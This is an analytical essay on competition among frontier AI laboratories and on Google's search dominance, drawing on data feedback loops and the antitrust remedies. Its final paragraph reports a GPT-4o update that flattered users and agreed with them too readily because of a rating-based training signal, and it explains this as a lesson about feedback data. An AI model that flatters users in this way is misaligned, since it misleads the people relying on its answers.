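Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China's own chip production lags behind. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the restrictions began. The lead has since shrunk to months, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers from following.

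Export controls may have more effect from now on, because American companies are building data centres at a pace that China will struggle to match without imported chips. By the formula above, each further tripling of the leader's compute advantage would add about five months to the lag. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on China's chipmakers and on how many chips Chinese companies can smuggle or rent.

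Chinese developers can rent chips they can't import. If the United States blocked these rentals and a developer could release a major model only every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. With less compute, each new model would probably be further behind at release, which would add to the lag.

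Leading laboratories could also act against distillation. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, losing it would set the follower back another five months. The surest way to prevent distillation is for a laboratory to keep its best models for itself or selected customers, but it would lose income. Partial measures may achieve little, since a follower needs only a few billion tokens to distill a model.

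### Whether an imitator can pass the leader

A follower that only copies can catch up if the leader stops improving, but it can't get ahead. Epoch AI thinks a developer with little compute can take the lead only through its own innovation. Copying can still help, because a follower that doesn't have to pay for the leader's discoveries can spend more on its own. DeepSeek, for example, has invented methods that make models cheaper to train and run. But testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute, and many of the most important ones, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

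Followers have passed the leaders in individual skills. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its release in July at front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. That same month, evaluators found it far behind at hacking. Chinese models have not passed the leaders overall. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

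A follower can also hurt the leader without passing it. By September, the best open-weight model on one index scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. If customers settle for the open model, the leader earns less to reinvest, which weakens one of the feedback loops that could make its lead grow. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap open models will destroy closed laboratories' profit margins, though they consider the outlook for those laboratories less bleak than it may seem.

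An open-weight developer that took the lead would have trouble keeping it, because rivals could download its model on the day of release. The developer could protect its lead by keeping its next model closed. Alibaba has already moved towards closed releases, and Meta has been backing away from open ones, although its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends partly on whether the most successful followers remain open.

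## New and returning laboratories at the frontier

Copying can keep a developer within a few months of the leader, but a laboratory that wants first place has to pay for research and compute on the leader's scale. In 2023, people in the industry disagreed about whether a new laboratory could still do that. Three laboratories have tried since. xAI, which Elon Musk founded that year, took first place within two years and then fell back. Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and passed it in 2026. Meta lost its place near the frontier and has only partly recovered it. No laboratory younger than xAI has taken first place.

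### The forecasts of 2023

AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* describes Anthropic's pitch deck for investors that spring. Anthropic proposed to raise $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as any then available. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

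It is too early to judge this, because the "subsequent cycles" are the generations of models after 2026, which have only just begun. But Anthropic itself doesn't treat the race as won. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so this is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a lead that nobody can close.

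When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited India in 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked him about Indian start-ups, and specifically about a small team with $10 million, according to Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit*. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Zee News reports that he also said it was the start-ups' job to try anyway. Storyboard18 reported that in February 2025 he explained he had been talking about the cost of staying at the frontier, which he still considered high. On that reading he was right, since no one has reached the frontier on a budget of around $10 million, though better-funded rivals did catch up with OpenAI within three years.

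In a leaked internal memo, Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote that he expected open models to overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the writer. Volunteers were adapting Meta's leaked Llama model for about $100 a time, and Sernau thought they were improving it faster than Google could improve its giant models. He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

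Open-weight models have instead stayed months behind, and customers pay large sums for the better models. Sernau's evidence was thin even then. One volunteer model had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot only in a test graded by GPT-4, a method he called suspect. He was right, though, that researchers who left Google took its knowledge with them, so secrecy couldn't protect the company for long. Both xAI and Anthropic began with people who had learned the work at other laboratories.

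### xAI's rise and fall

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. In 2024 it raised about $12 billion and, by its own account, took 122 days to build Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train most AI models). In July 2025, two years after the company was announced, its Grok 4 model ranked first on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

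xAI started from published methods and from people who had already applied them elsewhere, so it had little catching up to do in knowledge. It lacked hardware, and Musk could buy that quickly.

Holding first place was harder. In June 2026 Musk wrote that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and perhaps above it, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). But Anthropic had released the stronger Claude Fable 5 almost three weeks earlier, so even by Musk's account Grok had matched a model that no longer led. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.6 followed in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). As of December, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

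A shortage of chips doesn't explain this, since SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had trouble using the ones it had. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that delays in the connections and mismatched chips hampered SpaceX's efforts to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX rented it out instead. Musk is still building, and wants more than a million GPUs running at the newer Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). If hardware is what first put xAI in the lead, more of it could do so again, but xAI's recent record suggests that something else is now holding it back.

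### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In autumn 2024 it was still among the smaller players, alongside Mistral and Cohere, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that its staff grew from about 500 in late 2023 to 2,300 two years later. The table combines figures from Fast Company Middle East, Weber and Renbarger, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's victory lap*, and Nolan's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace.

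| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, spring 2023 | $4.6 billion | $27 billion |
| Annualised revenue, around the start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue, May 2026 | $47 billion | $30–33 billion (estimate) |
| Valuation, spring 2026 | $965 billion | $852 billion |

Anthropic began with about a sixth of OpenAI's valuation. Because OpenAI's valuation kept rising, Anthropic's had to grow 185-fold to match it, which took about three years. The revenue comparison is less certain than it looks, since The Information notes that how both companies count revenue has drawn scrutiny.

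Anthropic concentrated on businesses, which provided 85% of its revenue in 2025, while OpenAI got 70% of its revenue from individuals. Anthropic did especially well in programming. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of companies paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. A challenger could therefore win the most valuable customers without first matching ChatGPT's popularity.

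Anthropic also had help from large companies with their own interests in AI. A company that is behind the leader has a good reason to finance another challenger. Google owned about 10% of Anthropic by 2023, and cloud companies, including Amazon, supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026.

Anthropic's lead is recent and not very large. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that a slowdown and thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in those months because its models had become relatively less useful in practice.

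### Meta's incomplete return

Unlike the other two, Meta already had an AI research group, founded in 2013, and advertising income that could pay for data centres. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta responded by hiring rivals' researchers on extremely generous terms and investing about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI.

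A year later, Meta introduced a new family of models, starting with Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Unlike with Llama, it kept the weights private, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. The more capable Muse Wonder followed in October. Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score doesn't apply to Muse Wonder Full, an even stronger version, so the gap may be somewhat smaller for Meta's best model.

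Meta's troubles show that money alone guarantees little. No challenger has had less reason to worry about the cost of entry than Meta, which plans to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, slightly more than Anthropic has raised in total. However, much of that money supports Meta's other products, and data centres take time to affect the quality of models.

Younger laboratories can't compete on that scale. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, formerly its chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025. Each raised roughly $2 billion within about a year. Neither company has joined the leaders, although their founders knew how OpenAI worked. Inflection and Adept had tried earlier, but Microsoft and Amazon hired away many of their people in 2024. Mistral and Cohere are still operating, but Weber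 and Renbarger describe them as national champions for Europe and Canada rather than contenders for first place.

### Is the price of entry rising?

Reaching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, but competing for first place has become much more expensive. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Nobody publishes comparable figures for the best models of 2026, so the table relies on less direct evidence, including Meta's capital spending and the operating loss reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

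| Year | Meta's capital spending | What competing cost other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $28 billion | Anthropic plans a $1 billion model |
| 2024 | $39 billion | xAI raises $12 billion |
| 2025 | $72 billion | Anthropic's operating loss exceeds $8 billion |
| 2026 | Up to $145 billion | Anthropic spends $5.6 billion on compute in one quarter |

The last figure covers running Claude for customers as well as training it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, add up to as much as $740 billion.

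Anthropic rents nearly all of its computers, so its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. It has also spent little of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, while Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Reaching the front therefore took roughly $10 billion to $20 billion beyond what customers paid, two to four times the amount sought in the 2023 deck.

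A laboratory that started today would probably need far more money than Anthropic did. Anthropic's bills grew along with its revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. A newcomer would have to rent compute at 2026 scale from its first serious model, with no customers to help pay for it.

Anthropic signed deals for $517 billion of compute in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Tully counts $630 billion in the October prospectus, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of Tully's total, or $441 billion, which is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. These long contracts could ruin it if demand disappoints, but if demand holds up, they also reserve capacity that a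 challenger might have wanted. Stigler wouldn't have counted a high price as a barrier to entry if the incumbent had paid it too. But if the early contracts leave newcomers to bid for the scarce capacity that remains, newcomers pay a cost that the incumbents never did, which is a barrier even by his definition.

Time matters as well as money. Suppose a newcomer invents a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. It raises the money for a large data centre and waits 18 months for it. The established laboratories work out the method in six months and apply it at once on machines they already have. The newcomer has had its advantage for only six months, with hardly any computers to use it on. This is roughly what happened with reasoning models after o1. Renting an existing data centre shortens the wait, if one is available.

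### A leader that rents from a challenger

Demand for Claude had stretched Anthropic's computing capacity, while SpaceX had machines at xAI that it was struggling to use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In return it got the use of about 325,000 GPUs. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and put the eventual payment at about $3.1 billion a month.

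The deal offers a rare market price for a frontier-sized cluster. At the original rate, the $2 billion that one of the younger laboratories raised would have rented the cluster for about seven weeks, and the $10 million in the question to Altman would have rented it for about six hours.

The effect on the race is less obvious. The leader uses the challenger's hardware, which helps it stay ahead. But one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and SpaceX can spend that income on its next data centre. Either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. SpaceX told regulators it could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. If xAI had a promising model in early 2027, it could take the machines back by the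 end of May, though it would lose the rent.

### Who has more to gain from the next breakthrough

Challengers sometimes have a stronger incentive to innovate than leaders do. Jennifer Reinganum showed why in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, an incumbent and a challenger both pay for research. The timing of success is random, but a firm that spends more succeeds sooner on average, and a big enough invention gives the winner the whole market. Until then the incumbent keeps earning its old profits, so it has less to gain from speeding up its research.

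A firm that succeeds right away gains the value of winning minus the value of its present position. If winning is worth 100, an incumbent whose present position is worth 70 gains 30, while a challenger whose position is worth 20 gains 80. The challenger therefore spends more on research and is more likely to become the next leader. Josh Lerner found some support for this in the disk drive industry, where firms that trailed the leader innovated more (*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, 1997).

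Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982, because they assumed that whoever pays for an invention is sure to get it. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but two competing firms would earn 40 each. The challenger will pay up to 40 for an invention that lets it enter, while the monopolist will pay up to 60 to keep it out.

AI laboratories compete in research, where the outcome is uncertain, as in Reinganum's model, and for compute, where a contract gives the buyer exactly what it paid for. One might therefore expect challengers to produce more than their share of new ideas and leaders to outbid them for chips. Anthropic's use of Colossus fits the second expectation, but it is only one deal, and SpaceX had technical reasons for making it.

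Reinganum's effect is probably weak among the leading laboratories for now. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, while its bankers hoped for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Because its current profit is so small relative to that valuation, it has almost as much reason to keep innovating as any challenger. Google had more to lose in 2023, because a chatbot that answers questions directly can draw users away from its search advertisements.

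The effect also disappears when the challenger is too far behind. If winning is worth $100 billion and a serious attempt costs $20 billion, a challenger with a 30% chance should try and one with a 10% chance should give up. If the cost doubles to $40 billion, the first challenger should give up too. Rising entry costs can therefore drive out a challenger that was close enough to the leader to justify competing a year earlier.

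### Why there may be room for only two or three

Some people expect the market to settle into a stable oligopoly of two or three laboratories that nobody else finds worth challenging. Their argument assumes that the leaders hold better models in reserve and can release them when challenged. Suppose a newcomer spends $10 billion on a model that would earn $1.5 billion a month for as long as it was the best. If it stays the best for a year, it earns $18 billion. If the leaders release something better after three months, it earns $4.5 billion before customers leave. Investors who foresee this won't pay for the attempt, so the leaders may not have to respond at all. A monopoly is less likely, because large customers want a second supplier and will keep the runner-up in business.

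Leaders respond quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 just over a month after Opus 4.7, while still withholding the more powerful Mythos from most customers. It cited safety as the reason, but it could also release a withheld model if a rival caught up.

The argument is weaker against challengers who don't need a quick return. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg can pay for repeated attempts out of other businesses, and Meta has continued after results that might have forced a start-up to close. Customers also buy models that aren't the best if they are cheap enough. The membership and order of a small group of serious contenders can also change, even if the group has stopped growing. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all held first place since the start of 2025.

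### A newcomer with less reputation to lose

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, describe an advantage for newcomers. A famous company's reputation suffers if its model threatens a user or explains how to make a weapon, so the company has to give up some performance to make the model safer. A small company gets less attention, so it can put more of its effort into performance.

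Their model reduces this to a simple prediction problem. For every input there is one answer that performs best and another that is safest. Each company labels a fraction α of its training data with the first kind of answer and the rest with the second. With unlimited data, its predictions become a blend of the two, and its error on performance is

(1 − α)² · *d*

where *d* is the average squared difference between the two kinds of answer. If the incumbent must set α at 0.9 to protect its reputation, its error can't fall below 1% of *d*, whatever the size of its dataset. A newcomer with no safety requirement sets α at 1. Its error keeps falling as it collects data, and at some point it gets below the incumbent's floor. A finite dataset can therefore beat an infinite one.

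The newcomer's advantage grows with the size of the incumbent. With settings based on real language models, the data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's. Beyond a certain size, it grows only with the 0.75th power of the incumbent's data, so if the incumbent has 10,000 times more data, the newcomer needs 1,000 times more. Eventually the amount it needs stops growing. If the newcomer also has a safety requirement, the amount depends heavily on how much looser that requirement is than the incumbent's. Halving the difference between the two requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the difference is already small.

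Anthropic's caution with Mythos is the kind of burden that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. But they count only data as an obstacle for newcomers, and compute is now the more expensive one. Regulations often apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so a newcomer that trains at the leader's scale comes under the same rules. A reputation for safety may also benefit a company. Weber and Renbarger couldn't tell whether business customers cared about Anthropic's reputation, but it seemed to help the company keep its staff.

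Customers' experience with an incumbent's AI can also protect the incumbent. Xu and colleagues model a company that builds a product on an incumbent's AI and learns its quirks over time, which makes switching to a new supplier more expensive. If this learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. If it is strong, the incumbent charges little at first so that the customer uses the model heavily and stays. A newcomer must then also be good enough to make up for the experience the customer would lose by switching. The protection weakens if that experience carries over to other models.

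A challenger with enough money seems able to buy some of the experience that users gained with its rivals' models. SpaceX has agreed to a merger with Cursor, a coding assistant that combines models from several developers, and Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor's help, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The training included data from Cursor.

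## Web search, where users' data improved the leader

Web search provides a much longer record than AI of how users' data helps a leader. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and 89% in 2020. Its main challenger, Microsoft, has run a search engine since 2005 and spent about $100 billion on search over two decades, but that engine, Bing, has never handled more than 12% of American searches.

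Microsoft's Bing has caught up with Google on desktop computers, where its results are about as good, but its results are clearly worse on phones. Google still had about 84% of desktop searches around 2020, so the quality of its results can't fully explain its lead. Other possible explanations are the data it collects, its contracts with phone makers and browser developers, and users' habits. A US court weighed all of these in August 2024, when it ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

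### How clicks improve the results

A search engine copies much of the web into an index, finds pages that match a query, and ranks them. Clicks help with the ranking. If people who enter a query keep skipping the first result and choosing the third, the engine can move the third one up. An engine with more users therefore gets more clicks, which improve its rankings and attract more users.

A small search engine gets plenty of clicks for common queries, so the leader's advantage should be greatest for rare ones. An economist who testified for the government compared 3.7 million different phrases from searches on Google and Bing. Of these, 93% had been entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. On phones, the figures were 98.4% and 1%. Google trains Navboost, one of its most important ranking systems, on 13 months of clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

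Advertising revenue drives a second loop. More users attract more advertisers, and Google spends part of the revenue to be the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Being the default brings in more users and more clicks.

### What default placement is worth

Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Judge Amit Mehta (2025) wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* that roughly 50% of American searches went through the places these contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves.

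When the Firefox browser made Yahoo its default in 2014, Google's share of Firefox searches fell from 80–90% to 60–70%. The change moved about a fifth of searches, while most people went back to Google. Bing has about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, but that figure overstates the power of defaults because many people who prefer Google have already left Edge for Chrome.

Microsoft's attempt to become the default on Apple's devices shows how the money loop protected Google. In 2015, Microsoft offered Apple 90% of the revenue from a partnership, or a little under $20 billion over five years, and later offered all of it. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same period. By Google's calculation, Microsoft would have had to pay Apple a 122% revenue share to match Google's 33.75%, which implies that Google could earn about 3.6 times as much from the same placement.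 An Apple executive later testified that no price would have persuaded the company to switch. Microsoft could afford to keep improving Bing, but by the time of these offers it had no practical way to catch up on the iPhone.

### Paying people to try Bing

Most people who have Google as their default also say they prefer it, so market shares can't show how much each cause matters. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues separated the causes with a field experiment in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They then randomly assigned the users to a control group or one of three treatments.

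One group had to choose a search engine and got help changing the setting. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing, so inertia alone was not keeping many of them from an engine they wanted.

A second group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched. After the two weeks, they had to choose again without payment, and 33% of the switchers stayed with Bing. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

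People in a third group were offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody prompted them to choose again, and two months later 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of those still using it, 38% preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

Google users had a low opinion of Bing before they tried it. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. This lowered relevance ratings by slightly more than trying normal Bing had raised them, which suggests that users had expected Bing to be almost as bad as it was with its worst results on top. Google's default placement therefore protects it partly by ensuring that few people compare the two search engines.

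Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate what various policies would do to desktop search in the United States:

| Change | Google's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users choose an engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| No inertia or mistaken beliefs | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
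| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Google would keep about three quarters of the market even if everyone knew both engines and chose freely, so most of its lead reflects what people want. But Bing's share would more than double. Users lose so much in the last row because about a third of people never get round to changing a default, including some who strongly prefer Google.

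The participants take online surveys for money, so they may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The experiment also left out phones, where changing the default is harder and Google's lead is larger.

### Where the gains from data level off

To measure the value of data, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records. They followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not seen for a year, and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Clicks can also change because a news story gets old, so they counted only the changes they could attribute to which page Bing ranked first. Their estimate of the click rate *r* is

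r = a + 0.0056·(n^0.054 − 1)/0.054

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the same query and *a* is the rate at the start. This curve is close to a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in data brings a roughly similar improvement:

| Searches for a query | Extra searches needed | Rise in clicks on the top result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 1.6 points |
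| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.0 points |

One more search improves quality almost 700 times less in the last row than in the first. Despite these diminishing returns, a challenger that always has a tenth of the leader's data doesn't catch up as both collect more. It stays one row behind, and the gap in quality stays about the same.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. Di He and colleagues found in 2017 that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raises the click rate by about 2 points, compared with 1.5 from the formula. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found in 2023 that going from 1 to 5,000 searches raises it by 3 to 5 points, compared with 6.1 from the formula. None of these estimates shows a point where more data stops helping.

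But users barely respond to improvements of this size. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Reversing the order of Bing's results lowered the rate by 15.3 points but reduced Bing's market share in the experiment by only 3.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance. If the effect is proportional, a gain of 1.3 points in the click rate would add about 0.3 points of market share. Google found something similar in 2020, when it deliberately made its results worse for about three months. The loss of quality was twice what removing Wikipedia from the index would cause, but search revenue fell by less than 1%.

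The click loop is therefore weak at its last step, where better results are supposed to attract more users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the loop adds only about 1% to any change in market share. In RAND's model of two economies, a lead grows on its own only if one pass through the loop produces a gap larger than the original.

The court considered data much more important. An expert witness for Google had retrained its ranking systems on about as much data as Bing has, and concluded that data explained only 2.9% of the difference in quality. The court gave this little weight because Google would have no reason to pay to store so much data if it needed so little, and because its engineers had designed those systems using years of data that no rival ever had. The second objection also applies to the study by Allcott and colleagues, which measured how clicks improve the ranking of results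 for new queries but not how they help engineers invent better ranking methods or help sell advertisements. Even so, the study and Google's test make it unlikely that better rankings alone kept users from leaving. Google's income and default contracts probably did more to preserve its lead.

### When a data lead compounds

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have studied more generally how firms compete when they improve their products by learning from customers' data, which they call data-enabled learning. In their theory, the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve and how far along it each firm is.

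Suppose a product stops improving once its maker has data from a million customers. A leader with 100 million customers then has no advantage in quality over a challenger with two million. The challenger's difficulty is getting the first million. If the product keeps improving with more data, the leader stays ahead, but its lead compounds only if the extra quality wins enough customers to widen the gap in data. Search seems to keep improving with more data, but not by enough to win the leader the customers it would need to widen that gap.

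It also matters whether customers benefit from one another's data. Google pools clicks, so a person who enters a rare query benefits from everyone who entered it before. A newcomer without that data offers a worse product from the first day. A thermostat that learns one household's habits gets better only for that household. Its maker can easily keep existing customers but has no advantage with people who have never owned one. A challenger can compete for these new customers on equal terms, provided that enough of them keep arriving.

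### A remedy sixteen years later

The US government sued Google in 2020, eleven years after Google reached 80% of searches. Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025, and accepted some of the government's requests:

| Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|
| No exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini chatbot app | A ban on paying for default placement |
| No payments that depend on keeping a Google product in place for more than one year | The sale of Chrome, or possibly of the Android operating system |
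| Sharing parts of the search index and user data with qualified competitors | Sharing advertising data |
| Supplying competitors with search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms | Screens that ask people to choose a search engine |

The delay made a strong remedy harder to justify. Google argued that before the illegal conduct began, it already had 80% of searches, more data than its rivals and the best technology. Mehta did not accept that the contracts had made no difference, but he also found that they weren't the only reason for Google's dominance. Because he thought a remedy should reflect how strongly the evidence linked the contracts to the monopoly, he ordered changes in Google's behaviour but not a breakup. The cause of a lead becomes harder to show the longer the lead lasts, and nobody can observe how Bing would have developed with ten years of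 default placement on phones.

Mehta also worried that a payment ban would harm the companies that receive the money. Google's payments covered about 80% of the operating budget of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that without a ban, the remedies barely touch the conduct at the centre of the case. The experiment partly supports this criticism. In the estimates, data sharing had almost no effect on Google's share, while the policies that got people to use Bing had large effects. Choice screens, which Mehta rejected, would have achieved little by themselves.

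Shared data may be more useful to a company smaller than Bing, because the first few searches for a query are the most valuable. It could also help companies that don't run a conventional search engine. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble qualifying for the data. A qualified competitor has to protect the data, pose no risk to national security, and show every year that it still plans to compete.

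The judgment lasts six years and was due to take effect in early February 2026, 60 days after the court entered it. Even on that schedule, competitors would not begin to benefit until more than 16 years after Google reached 80%. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, warned that appeals could take years and that a court might suspend the remedies in the meantime.

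### Chatbots as a different kind of challenger

*How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that the 2024 ruling mentioned ChatGPT only twice, but chatbots were central to the remedies decision a year later. Judge Mehta noted that no witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, while the first witness at the remedies hearing did. He concluded that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, which made him more reluctant to ban Google's payments. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

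Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* disputes this reasoning, because no rival in generative AI has nearly as many customers as Google, and Google is adding AI to all of its products. Mehta's order partly addresses this problem by extending the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, but Google can still promote Gemini to users of its other services.

By early 2025, ChatGPT had used a different technology to build a huge audience without clearly shrinking Google's. Google estimated that ChatGPT received about 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for its own Gemini app. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it began showing AI-written answers with its results.

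ChatGPT was also not yet competing for most of the searches that earn Google money. About 20% of Google's queries show an intention to buy something, and in 2025 people rarely used chatbots for those. A chatbot could therefore answer many of the other 80% while Google kept most of the advertising income that pays for default placement. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still considered search engines and chatbots overlapping products, each with uses the other lacked.

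The technology alone could not overcome Google's advantages. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, used AI to make up for its lack of user data, and by 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own systems. It closed in 2023 because it couldn't get the major browsers to offer it even as an optional default and attracted too few regular users. Neeva asked people to replace a search engine they already liked, while ChatGPT gave them a reason to seek it out by offering things Google's search engine didn't, such as writing text and code.

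### Does usage data improve AI models?

A language model can become useful without a large user base, because it learns mainly from text that people have already written. Google, for example, built LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2 without data from its search users. But a chatbot that looks up current information still needs a search engine to choose good pages, and click data remains valuable for that. A developer may therefore depend on click data like Google's to find sources, even if its model doesn't need that data to write the answer.

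OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024, while Anthropic's Claude had 3%. Anthropic still passed it in 2026, which suggests that pooled conversations improve models less than the search loop would imply. Usage data may still be valuable, because Claude was especially popular with programmers, whose work may teach a model more than casual conversation does. xAI's use of data from the coding assistant Cursor suggests that AI developers value such records.

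More feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often reward an answer because they like it, whereas a programmer's tests can show whether code works. Usage data is therefore much more useful when it shows whether the model succeeded.

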